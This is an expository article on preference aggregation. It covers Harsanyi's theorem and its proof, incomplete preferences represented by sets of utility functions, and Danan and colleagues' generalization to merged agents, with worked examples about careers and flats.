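# Aggregating agents with incomplete preferences or non-expected-utility risk attitudes

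## Harsanyi's theorem and the assumptions behind a weighted sum

Preference aggregation is the problem of combining the preferences of several agents into the preferences of one, as when a government chooses on behalf of its citizens or a couple buys a house. Harsanyi's theorem shows that, under assumptions that look mild, a single agent formed from several agents with different goals must maximize a weighted sum of their goals, in which each member's goals have a fixed weight. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, offered the theorem in support of utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the largest total of well-being. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, applied the idea to AI, suggesting that AIs wanting to cooperate might build a new AI that optimizes a weighted average of their utility functions.

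Economists call the single agent society, the social planner or the social observer. "Merged agent" is a plainer name that fits all three.

### Lotteries, acts and expected utility

Harsanyi's theorem relies on the agents' preferences between gambles to provide the quantities that are added up. A ranking of sure outcomes alone can't provide them, because it gives only the order of the outcomes.

A lottery is an option that gives outcomes with known probabilities, like a bet on a fair roulette wheel. An act is an option whose outcome depends on the state of the world, with no probabilities given. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella is an act that leaves you comfortable if it stays dry and miserable if it rains. Harsanyi worked with lotteries, so all his agents face the same probabilities.

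John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard theory of preferences over lotteries in 1944. It has four axioms.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent who simply has no view on how two lotteries compare breaks it.
- Transitivity: an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A. This rules out going round in circles, where a trader could charge the agent a fee on every lap.
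- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out treating an outcome as so terrible that no chance of it, however tiny, is worth a modest gain.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking. This rules out letting a part that both options share sway the choice between them.

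The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the many people to whom continuity sounds wrong when the terrible outcome is death and the gain is $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The preferences determine this function only up to scale and zero point, so one may multiply it by any positive number and add any constant. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get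 0.75. If they get 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok must get 4. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, which determine only that Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

This matters once there are two travellers. They might agree on every lottery, so that one utility function represents both, even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely considers it the least bad option. Preferences over lotteries give each agent a separate utility scale, with no common unit for comparing utilities between agents.

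The standard theory of choice among acts is subjective expected utility, which Leonard Savage axiomatized in 1954. An agent who satisfies his axioms behaves as if it has a single probability distribution over the states, and ranks acts by their expected utility under that distribution. Suppose a dry walk without an umbrella has utility 1, a wet one 0, and a walk with an umbrella 0.8 in any weather. The agent then takes the umbrella whenever its probability of rain is above 0.2. Savage's axioms determine an agent's probabilities uniquely, but another agent may have different ones.

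Work on merging agents often uses two further conditions. The Pareto principle requires the merged agent to share any preference between acts that all members hold before the uncertainty is resolved. Statewise dominance requires an agent to prefer one act to another if its outcome is better in every state. Anyone who maximizes subjective expected utility satisfies statewise dominance, because an act with a better outcome in every state has a higher expected utility. When the members share their probabilities and maximize expected utility, the merged agent can satisfy both conditions. In other cases, much of the difficulty comes from conflicts between the two.

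### The theorem

Suppose that every member and the merged agent satisfy the four axioms over the same set of lotteries. Write u₁, …, uₙ for the members' utility functions and u₀ for the merged agent's. The exact result has two parts, which Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, set side by side:

- Pareto indifference requires the merged agent to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It holds if and only if u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b for some constant b and some weights a₁, …, aₙ, which may have any sign.
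- Pareto preference requires the merged agent to find one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does. It holds if and only if the same formula holds with no weight below zero.

Pareto indifference alone allows a member to have a negative weight, which means the merged agent works against that member. Only Pareto preference yields what we would want to call a weighted-sum merger.

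A small case shows both parts at work. Two agents face three outcomes:

| Outcome | Utility for agent 1 | Utility for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 |
| z | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A coin flip between x and y has expected utility 0.5 for each agent. Outcome z gives each of them 0.6, so both prefer z to the coin flip.

Suppose a merged agent ranks z below both x and y, perhaps because its designer disliked half-measures. If the agent maximizes expected utility, it assigns x and y higher utilities than z, so the average of those two utilities is also higher than z's. It therefore prefers the coin flip to z, even though both members prefer z.

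Such an agent still has a weighted-sum formula. If its utilities are 1 for x, 1 for y and 0 for z, then u₀ = 6 − 5u₁ − 5u₂. It also satisfies Pareto indifference, but only trivially, because no two different lotteries over x, y and z leave both agents indifferent. The negative weights show that it violates Pareto preference.

With non-negative weights w for agent 1 and 1 − w for agent 2, the merged agent's utilities are w for x, 1 − w for y and 0.6 for z. Outcome z ranks first if w lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Above that range x ranks first, and below it y does, but z never ranks last.

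Three outcomes are too few to show why the rule has to be a sum rather than a formula that also rewards equality. We can add a fourth outcome, v, that gives both agents 0.49, and have the merged agent sum the two utilities and add a bonus of 0.1 to any outcome that treats the agents equally. It then scores v at 1.08 and x and y at 1 each, so it picks v over the coin flip, although both agents prefer the flip, 0.5 to 0.49. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses this argument against including a separate term for equality in the goals of an AI built to serve humanity. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to give an AI the goals that people would have on reflection.) An egalitarian may well answer that a guaranteed equal split is worth a loss of 0.01 to each agent. That position is coherent, but it requires giving up either the Pareto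 principle for gambles or expected utility for the merged agent.

### Why it is true

Coulhon and Mongin (1989) argue that Harsanyi's original proof was faulty and give a general proof to replace it. The tidiest argument is probably the geometric one in De Meyer and Mongin's *A note on affine aggregation* (1995).

For any two lotteries p and q, we can list the expected utility the merged agent gains by getting p instead of q, followed by each member's gain. This list of n + 1 numbers is a point in space. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so mixing lotteries mixes the points in the same proportions. The set of points for all pairs of lotteries is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. It is also symmetric about the origin, because swapping p and q reverses every sign. Because the set has these two properties, scaling its points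 by every positive factor produces a complete flat space through the origin (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) without adding any new directions.

Pareto preference rules out one region of the space, where the merged agent loses and no member does, so the flat space does not meet that region. A hyperplane (a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space) separates two convex sets that do not meet, given some conditions that hold here. Because the flat space extends forever in both directions, it can stay on one side of the hyperplane only if it is parallel to it. Every point in the collection therefore satisfies a single linear equation, which can be rearranged to make the merged agent's gain a weighted sum, a₁ times the first member's gain plus a₂ times the second's, and so on.

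The signs of the weights come from the shape of the banned region, which extends without limit in the direction of gains for each member, so a surface with a negative weight would eventually cut into it. Under Pareto indifference, the banned region is only a half-line, on which the merged agent loses and the members neither gain nor lose. A surface can avoid a half-line at almost any tilt, so Pareto indifference doesn't determine the signs.

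This argument depends on convexity, which comes from the expected-utility form. If even one agent ranks gambles in a way that is not linear in the probabilities, the points need not form a convex set, and the surface the argument requires may not exist.

All the weights are strictly positive if, in addition to satisfying Pareto indifference, the merged agent strictly prefers one option to another whenever at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference. A weaker rule, which constrains the merged agent only when every member strictly prefers the same option, does not by itself guarantee a weighted sum. In De Meyer and Mongin's counterexample, two members have exactly opposite preferences, so the rule never applies and the merged agent is free to care about something that neither of them values. The theorem holds again if there is at least one pair of options, C and D, such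 that every member strictly prefers C to D.

The forum post on CEV illustrates this with a sweetening argument. Suppose every member is indifferent between A and B, but the merged agent prefers B. Now suppose we mix a small chance of C into A and an equal chance of D into B, where every member prefers C to D. Every member now prefers the A mixture to the B mixture. By continuity, the merged agent still prefers the B mixture if the added chances are small enough, so it overrides a unanimous strict preference.

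### Where the weights come from

The theorem guarantees that weights exist but does not determine their size. In the example above, a merged agent that always picks x (for example, with w = 0.9) satisfies Harsanyi's premises, and so does one that picks z.

The weights depend on the scale chosen for each agent's utilities. Multiplying agent 1's utilities by ten changes nothing about agent 1, but its weight must then be divided by ten to keep the merged agent's preferences the same. Calling the weights equal therefore means nothing until the scales are fixed. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, observe that Harsanyi saw this in 1955, when he allowed that each observer would arrive at a personal weighting. He later proposed choosing the agents' scales so that the weights come out equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that none of the theorem's assumptions justifies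 this.

Even with the scales settled, several sets of weights may describe the same merged agent. If two members have the same utility function, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give the same result as 0.5 and 0.5. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) gives a case in which the third member's utility function is twice the sum of the other two. Then 2u₁ + 2u₂ is the same function as 4u₁ + 4u₂ − u₃, so an agent that never goes against its members' unanimous preferences can still be described with a negative weight. A diversity condition removes the ambiguity by requiring that, for each member, there are two options which that member ranks strictly and all the others find equally good. The three-outcome example meets this condition. A lottery with a 0.4 chance of x and a 0.6 chance of y is exactly as good as z for agent 2 and worse for agent 1. Swapping the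 two chances makes the lottery exactly as good as z for agent 1 and worse for agent 2.

Amartya Sen complained that a serious derivation of utilitarianism should fix the weights independently of the members' utility functions. Mongin (1994) addressed this part of the complaint in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. He considered a rule that takes any set of utility functions the members might have and returns a ranking for the merged agent. Suppose the rule satisfies Harsanyi's conditions for every set and compares two options using only the members' utilities for those two. Then the same weights apply to every set, and they are unique up to a common factor. Making the weights equal requires a further condition, that the rule treat the members alike. Utilities must also now be comparable between members, since someone whose utilities are ten times as large has ten times the influence. That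 comparison has to come from outside the preferences, whether from a theory of well-being or, for agents who merge by agreement, presumably from a bargain.

### Whether the sum measures welfare

Another dispute is about what the sum adds up. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) notes that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. Harsanyi's theorem seemed to fill this gap, but Sen replied that it was "primarily a representation theorem". Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent how an agent chooses between lotteries, and one can deny that they measure how well the agent's life goes.

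John Weymark, an economist who surveyed the debate in 1991, sharpened the objection. Suppose we represent each member's preferences by the exponential of expected utility instead of by expected utility itself. The new numbers rank every lottery the same way, so they represent the preferences equally well, but the merged agent now maximizes a weighted sum of their logarithms. Whether the merged agent maximizes a weighted sum of the members' utilities therefore depends on which representation we choose.

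Fleurbaey and Mongin answered with a utilitarian observer who ranks only sure outcomes, and ranks them by total welfare. They assume only that each member's welfare index orders sure outcomes as the member does. Then they suppose that the observer's ranking extends to all lotteries in a way that satisfies the four axioms and Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's theorem now applies to the observer, so the same ranking of outcomes has two additive descriptions, one in welfare and one in the members' expected-utility numbers. When one member's welfare rises by a fixed amount, the effect on the observer's utility can depend only on total welfare in the first description, and only on that member's own welfare level in the second. If the members' welfare levels can vary independently, the two descriptions agree everywhere only when this effect is constant. So each member's welfare index is itself one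 of that member's expected-utility functions, and any other merged agent who meets Harsanyi's conditions maximizes a weighted sum of welfare.

That is a substantive answer to Sen, but it does not establish equal weights, and it depends on the supposition that a utilitarian's ranking extends to lotteries in that way. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that a critic may reject the axioms or the Pareto principle for the social observer. Greaves argues in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the dispute is largely about words. On this view, words like "well-being" did not pick out one exact quantity before decision theory, so Harsanyi had nothing to confuse utility with.

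Whether the weighted sum measures anybody's welfare matters less for merging agents than the length of the debate suggests, because a merged agent can choose as if it maximized the sum either way.

### The premises

One reader of the forum post on CEV argued that the right response to someone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion is "tell me which of my premises you dislike," not that the conclusion is mathematics and therefore settled. Harsanyi's theorem has several premises, and according to Danan and colleagues, most attempts to drop one have ended in impossibility results.

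- Every member, and the merged agent too, can rank every pair of options.
- All of them use the same probabilities. With acts in place of lotteries, this becomes a substantial assumption about their beliefs.
- Each of them has a single probability distribution, and none minds whether the probabilities are known or unknown.
- All of them obey independence, so that a bad outcome counts in proportion to its probability and no more.
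- Unanimous preference between gambles binds the merged agent, even where a principle of equal treatment would point the other way.
- The merged agent satisfies the axioms in the first place. The Pareto principle does not require this. Members who each maximize expected utility could hand their affairs to a committee that does not, and it would take a further argument to show that they had made a mistake.

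## Incomplete preferences as sets of utility functions

Doubts about completeness are as old as expected utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" that the axiom was an appropriate idealization. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" because he saw no reason why a rational person must have a definite preference between every pair of lotteries.

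An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. We call such a pair unranked.

### Telling a gap from a tie

An agent that is indifferent between two options may behave the same way as one that has no ranking of them. The usual way to distinguish the two cases is to improve one option slightly. Suppose someone has no preference between a career as a lawyer (A) and one as a philosopher (B). Let A+ be the legal career with $1,000 more in salary, which she prefers to A. If she were indifferent between A and B, transitivity would require her to prefer A+ to B as well. So if she still has no preference between A+ and B, she was not indifferent between A and B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Savage hinted at this argument in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version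 in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

The argument assumes transitivity. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, assumes completeness instead, and concludes from the same judgments about the two careers that she is indifferent between A and B and that transitivity fails. He is right that we can't tell from the example alone which axiom to drop. Real people may well violate both. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports both violations together in experimental data, and notes that nobody has yet built a standard independence-based model that allows for both. The theory below keeps transitivity and drops completeness.

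The test also doesn't rule out ignorance. Someone who prefers one career but hasn't worked out which may be just as unmoved by the extra $1,000, because she doesn't know how strong her preference is and so small a sum is unlikely to reverse it. Donald Regan argued that a fully rational person in such a case would only be uncertain how the options compare, so she would still have something to find out, perhaps by spending a summer in a law firm. Derek Parfit thought that some comparisons are imprecise in themselves, and that the imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", so she could learn everything relevant and still have no ranking.

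A set of preference relations can also represent an observer's ignorance. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe methods in which an analyst keeps every preference relation that fits a person's answers so far, and treats one option as "necessarily preferred" to another only if all those relations agree. The resulting ranking has gaps even if the person's own preferences have none. Choices can sometimes reveal the difference. Suppose the analyst knows that the person either prefers both A and A+ to B, or prefers B to both. Then the person will never choose A over B on Monday and B over A+ on Tuesday, whereas someone whose own preferences have gaps might.

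Cailloux and Destercke also think there is good evidence that people's preferences are incomplete. In one study they cite, Amos Tversky and colleagues asked 104 people to choose between cleaning up a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year and cleaning it up partially for $250,000 a year, and 48% chose the complete clean-up. When the researchers asked 170 others to fill in a missing value that would make the two programmes equally good, only 12% gave answers that favoured the complete clean-up. Random error would not explain such a systematic shift. But the shift shows incompleteness only if a preference must stay the same when the form of the question changes, as Cailloux and Destercke's definition requires. One could also say that people have a complete preference for each form of question.

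### The representation theorem

Aumann's theory represents an incomplete preference with a single utility function. If the agent prefers lottery p to lottery q, then p has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility doesn't imply a preference. In a correction with the same title as his original paper, Aumann (1964) admitted that one of his theorems was false as stated and repaired it with stronger assumptions. Gorno and Monteiro (2021) stress in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* that when two options get the same number, this kind of function doesn't show whether the agent is indifferent between them or has no ranking.

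Using a set of functions solves this problem. Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells (1998) and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) proved the theorem that most later work relies on. Danan and colleagues state it for a finite set of outcomes. A preference over lotteries satisfies reflexivity, transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity if and only if there is a convex set U of utility functions such that

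p is at least as good as q exactly when Σₓ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σₓ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

Reflexivity, the only part of completeness that is kept, means that every lottery is at least as good as itself. The agent strictly prefers p to q if no function in U gives p a lower expected utility and at least one gives it a higher one. It is indifferent if every function gives the two lotteries equal expected utility. If one function gives p a higher expected utility and another gives q a higher one, the agent does not rank them or, as Kurata and Nakamura (2026) put it in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, reserves its judgment. If a single function is enough to represent the agent's preferences, they are ordinary expected-utility preferences.

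Ordinary continuity requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. With incomplete preferences, such a mixture may not exist, so continuity needs a new form. Suppose an agent has two utility functions, which give the best option (2, 2), the worst (0, 0) and the middle one (0.5, 1.5). Every mixture of the best and the worst has the same expected utility under both functions, so none is exactly as good as the middle one. The replacement is a condition on limits. If the agent prefers every mixture of x and y to z, however small the share of x, then y must be at least as good as z. Danan and colleagues call the change a slight strengthening, and it makes no difference for agents who have complete preferences and obey independence.

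The choice of limit condition matters more when lotteries can spread their probability over infinitely many outcomes. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, showed that the weaker condition then doesn't guarantee that a set of utility functions can represent the preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had assumed the stronger condition that if two sequences of lotteries converge, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second.

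### An agent with two utility functions

Suppose the person choosing a career has these two utility functions:

| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| A (law) | 1 | 0 |
| A+ (law with a higher salary) | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| B (philosophy) | 0 | 1 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, so she prefers A+ to A. A is better than B under u but worse under v, so she has no ranking of A and B. She also has no ranking of A+ and B, because u assigns them 1.1 and 0, while v assigns them 0.1 and 1. This is the pattern in the small-improvement test.

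A big enough improvement does make the two careers comparable. If the salary rise added 1 to both functions instead of 0.1, the law career would be worth 2 under u and 1 under v, and she would prefer it to philosophy. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, give a similar example of someone who can't rank one unit of fame against one unit of love but prefers two units of either to one of the other.

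When she moves from one lottery over the three careers to another, the changes in the three probabilities add up to zero, so two of them determine the third. If the probability of A+ changes by a and that of B changes by b, the expected value of u changes by 0.1a − b and that of v by 0.1a + b. The new lottery is at least as good exactly when neither expected value falls, which means a must be at least ten times the absolute value of b. For example, she prefers a lottery with a 46% chance of A, a 50% chance of A+ and a 4% chance of B to getting A for sure. If the chance of B rises to 6% and that of A falls to 44%, she no longer ranks the lottery against getting A for sure.

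### The geometry

On a graph with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical, the changes she welcomes form a narrow wedge that opens to the right, between lines with slopes 0.1 and −0.1. The expected value of u is constant along the upper line, and that of v along the lower. The wedge's mirror image on the left contains the changes for the worse. She has no ranking for the remaining changes.

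The axioms produce a shape like this for any number of outcomes. Suppose that moving from q to p changes the probabilities by the same amounts as moving from q′ to p′. Then a half-and-half mixture of p and q′ is the same lottery as a half-and-half mixture of p′ and q. By independence, p is at least as good as q exactly when the p–q′ mixture is at least as good as the q–q′ mixture. This is also the condition for p′ to be at least as good as q′. So the ranking of two lotteries depends only on the change in probabilities between them. The size of that change doesn't matter, because replacing p with a mixture of p and q shrinks the change without affecting the ranking against q.

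Only the direction of a change now matters. By transitivity, one acceptable change followed by another is also acceptable, so the acceptable directions form a convex cone, which generalizes the wedge. Continuity makes the cone closed, meaning that it includes its boundary.

The utility functions whose expected value never falls in any direction inside the preferred cone form a cone of their own, called the dual cone. For any direction outside the preferred cone, some hyperplane separates that direction from the cone, by the same geometric fact that lies behind Harsanyi's theorem. The hyperplane's tilt defines a utility function whose expected value never falls in a direction inside the cone but falls in the outside direction. Unanimity among the functions in the dual cone therefore picks out exactly the directions in the preferred cone. If the agent has complete preferences and is not indifferent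 to everything, the preferred cone is half of the whole space, and only one utility function fits, up to scale and zero point.

### What averaging changes

The preference determines the preferred cone uniquely, but many sets of utility functions can represent the same preference. Two sets do so exactly when they generate the same dual cone through positive multiples, sums, added constants and limits. In our example, we can use the pair u and v, the set of all weighted averages of u and v, or the pair 10u and v + 3. Each function can be rescaled and shifted separately, so the agent's preferences provide no exchange rate between a unit of u and a unit of v.

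A completion of an incomplete preference is a complete preference that keeps all its strict preferences and indifferences. We can get one by choosing a weight λ strictly between 0 and 1 and ranking options by the single function λu + (1 − λ)v. With λ at 0 or 1, some strict preferences would turn into ties. This function gives A a utility of λ, A+ a utility of λ + 0.1 and B a utility of 1 − λ.

| Weight λ on u | Ranking, best first |
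|---|---|
| below 0.45 | B, A+, A |
| between 0.45 and 0.5 | A+, B, A |
| above 0.5 | A+, A, B |

A+ ties with B at a weight of exactly 0.45, and A ties with B at 0.5. No weight reproduces the original agent's preferences, because that agent does not rank B against either A or A+.

Even an equal average of her two functions adds an exchange rate that her preferences left open. It makes her indifferent between law and philosophy, so an extra $1,000 would decide her career, though it wasn't enough to do so under her original preferences. As with Harsanyi's weights, what counts as "equal" also depends on how the functions are scaled. 10u represents the same preferences as u, but the average of 10u and v gives A a value of 5 and B only 0.5.

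### Preferring a gamble to all of its prizes

Suppose another career, C, is worth 0.4 under both functions. A coin flip between A and B is worth 0.5 under both, so the agent prefers the flip to C. But she prefers neither A nor B to C, because each is worse than C under one of the functions.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, thinks this is a mistake. In his example, a consumer can trade two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges, and can't rank either trade against keeping what he has. An even chance of the two trades brings an average gain of one apple and one orange, which the consumer would welcome, but he will actually get only one of the trades. Under Lederman's axiom of Negative Dominance, one lottery is preferable to another only if some outcome of the first is preferable to some outcome of the second. Agents with complete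 preferences obey the axiom under any reasonable theory. Lederman proves that it conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and he constructs a consistent theory that keeps the axiom and weakens independence.

A defender of independence can reply that the flip is a better prospect than C under each of the agent's ways of valuing careers, even though neither outcome is a better career than C. It is hard to say who is right. Lederman's intuition has some force, but without full independence the argument for the cone fails, and we can no longer use it to derive the set of expected-utility functions.

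The multi-utility theory handles Caspar Hare's puzzle about "sugar" more easily. Let B+ be B with a similar small improvement. One action gives A+ if a coin lands heads and B+ if it lands tails, while another gives B on heads and A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no ranking of the two results. But the first action offers the same even chance of law or philosophy as the second, plus a bonus, so u and v both favour it. Hare agrees that we should choose the first action, though philosophers still dispute this. Negative Dominance also allows us to prefer it, since A+ is preferable to A.

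### Gaps in tastes and gaps in beliefs

So far, the probabilities have been known, and preferences have been incomplete because of the agent's tastes. An agent may instead know exactly what it wants but be unsure how likely the outcomes are. In the standard model, which Truman Bewley proposed in 1986, the agent has one utility function and a set of priors (probability distributions over the states of the world). One act is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. Economists call these Bewley preferences.

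Suppose the walker from the umbrella example has priors that put the chance of rain anywhere between 10% and 40%. Going without an umbrella then has an expected utility between 0.6 and 0.9, while taking one has an expected utility of 0.8. She can't rank the two acts, and she still couldn't if the umbrella were slightly nicer and worth 0.82. But her single utility function ranks every pair of lotteries with known probabilities. An agent with incomplete tastes may be unable to rank even two certain outcomes, as with law and philosophy.

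We could also require only that *some* prior, rather than every prior, favour an act at least weakly. Economists call such preferences justifiable. They are complete but can violate transitivity. The walker would count as indifferent between going without an umbrella and taking either one, but would still prefer the nicer umbrella to the ordinary one. Choosing between the two requirements is again Raleigh's choice between two axioms, now applied to beliefs. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) studies preferences between these extremes, some of which are neither complete nor transitive.

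In *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012), Efe Ok, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella separated indecision about beliefs from indecision about tastes and gave axioms for agents with a single prior and many utility functions. Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni (2013) allowed for both kinds of indecision, using a set of pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function. Robert Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* shows that if we simply drop completeness, the utility of an outcome may depend on the state in which it occurs. Nau needs a stronger axiom to prevent this.

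### Choosing between unranked options

A set of utility functions describes what an agent prefers, but it doesn't determine how the agent chooses between options it doesn't rank, so two agents with the same set can behave quite differently.

Under the rule Amartya Sen called maximization, an agent may choose any option unless it prefers another available one. From A, A+ and B, the agent may take A+ or B but not A. If only A and B are available, it may take either. The more incomplete an agent's preferences are, the more options this rule tends to permit.

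An agent that holds A+ may swap it for B and later swap B for A. The rule permits each swap, but the agent ends up with something worse than it started with. Money-pump arguments use such sequences to show that incomplete preferences are irrational. John Broome replies that an agent that chooses a philosophy career over the better of two law careers is also committed to choosing it over the worse one, unless the agent disowns its earlier decision. Ruth Chang holds that a person who commits to one option can thereby create new reasons that count against switching back. Her proposal covers options that are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She thinks no choice between two options can be justified if they are not comparable in any way.

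An agent could also adopt a completion and maximize that. Gorno and Monteiro point out that if an option maximizes a one-way utility function, no available option is better. But an option can meet that standard without maximizing any mixture of u and v. When the choice is between A, B and C, Sen's rule permits C because nothing is better than it. No mixture of u and v selects C, however, because A or B is worth at least 0.5 under every mixture. If the agent can also flip a coin between A and B, Sen's rule excludes C too.

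Other proposals favour the status quo or sure payments. Bewley suggested that agents stay with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every prior. For lotteries over money, *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* uses the same set of utility functions to construct a complete preference. Each function determines the sure amount that is as good as the lottery, and the agent values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. Taking the lowest amount can reduce the value of a gamble but not of a sure payment, which helps to explain why people pay extra for certainty. However, the resulting preference can violate independence.

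## Combining agents with incomplete preferences

Danan and colleagues proved a generalized form of Harsanyi's theorem without the completeness axiom, for lotteries with known probabilities. In their theorem, every agent, including the merged one, satisfies the other axioms and therefore has a set of utility functions instead of a single one.

Write U₁, …, Uₙ for the members' sets and U₀ for the merged agent's. As before, the theorem has two parts:

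- The merged agent satisfies Pareto preference if and only if every function in U₀ has the form θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ, where each uᵢ comes from Uᵢ, no weight θᵢ is below zero and γ is a constant. (This part needs a technical condition, discussed below.)
- The merged agent satisfies Pareto indifference if and only if every function in U₀ has the form (α₁u₁ − β₁v₁) + … + (αₙuₙ − βₙvₙ) + γ, where uᵢ and vᵢ both come from Uᵢ and no α or β is below zero.

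Two functions in U₀ may use different weights and different functions from the same member's set. Danan and colleagues call the second form bi-utilitarian because each member can enter the sum twice, once positively and once negatively. If a member has only one function, the two entries combine into a single multiple of it, which may be positive or negative. So if every agent has a single function, the form reduces to Harsanyi's.

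### Two people and four flats

Danan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with four unnamed outcomes. We can turn these into flats that Nora and Sam might rent together.

| Flat | Nora, u₁ | Sam, s | Sam, t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, above a jazz club | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Central, plain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Suburban, with a garden | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suburban, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nora cares only about living centrally, and her preferences are complete. Sam doesn't care about location. He would like a garden and has no settled view about living above a jazz club. Under s the club is as good as a garden, and under t it is as bad as a garden is good. His set contains s, t and all their weighted averages. He can't rank the club flat against either of the plain flats, but he prefers the garden flat to the club flat, because the garden flat is better under t and equally good under s.

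Suppose the merged agent has complete preferences, satisfies Pareto preference and gives Nora and Sam a weight of ½ each. It must also use some average of Sam's functions, λs + (1 − λ)t. The plain central flat and the garden flat get ½ each, the plain suburban flat gets 0 and the club flat gets λ. If λ is above ½, the club flat comes first. If it is below ½, both the garden flat and the plain central flat rank above it. Harsanyi's theorem left only the weights open, but here somebody must also choose λ, which settles how much jazz counts for Sam when Sam has not settled this himself.

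Danan and colleagues mention in a footnote a quick way to see why the first part of the theorem holds in this case. We can replace Sam with two imaginary people who have complete preferences, one with the function s and the other with t. Sam finds a lottery at least as good as another exactly when both of them do, so the replacement doesn't change what the Pareto principle requires. Harsanyi's theorem then applies to three people and gives u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂s + θ₃t + γ, with no negative weights. The sum θ₂s + θ₃t is a multiple of some weighted average of s and t, and that average is already in Sam's set.

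### The proof by cones

The shortcut works when finitely many utility functions can represent each member's preferences. The general proof uses each agent's cone of acceptable changes in probabilities, and the dual cone of utility functions whose expected value those changes never reduce.

1. A change that every member accepts lies in all their preferred cones at once. Pareto preference requires the merged agent to accept it too. So the merged agent's preferred cone contains the intersection of the members' cones.
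2. Taking dual cones reverses this relation, because the more changes a cone contains, the fewer functions never fall under any of them. Each of the merged agent's functions therefore belongs to the dual of the intersection. In other words, its expected value never falls under a change that all the members accept.
3. The dual of the intersection consists of the sums we can form by taking one function from each member's dual cone, together with the limits of such sums. To see why, suppose that some function f is neither a sum of this kind nor a limit of them. A hyperplane then separates f from the sums, and its tilt defines a change in probabilities under which f falls and no member's functions do. Every member accepts that change, so f is not in the dual of the intersection after all.
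4. Limits aside, each function in a member's dual cone is a non-negative multiple of some function in that member's set, plus a constant. Adding up one such function for each member gives the formula in the theorem.

For the tilt in the third step to be a change in probabilities, its entries must sum to zero. They do, because the dual cones contain every constant function, positive and negative, and these can all lie on one side of a hyperplane only if it assigns them the value zero.

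For Pareto indifference, we apply the same argument to the changes that leave each member indifferent. If a change leaves Sam indifferent, so does its reverse, so these changes form a flat space instead of a wedge. The dual of that space contains differences between Sam's functions as well as sums. His functions that enter with a plus sign average into one function in his set, and those with a minus sign average into one as well, so two functions per member are always enough.

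### Why one function per member may not be enough

A merged agent could assign utilities of 4 to the club flat, 1 each to the plain central flat and the garden flat, and 0 to the plain suburban flat. This agent trivially satisfies Pareto indifference, because Nora and Sam are never both indifferent between two different lotteries over the four flats. Its utility function has a bi-utilitarian form, u₀ = u₁ + 2s − t, as the theorem requires.

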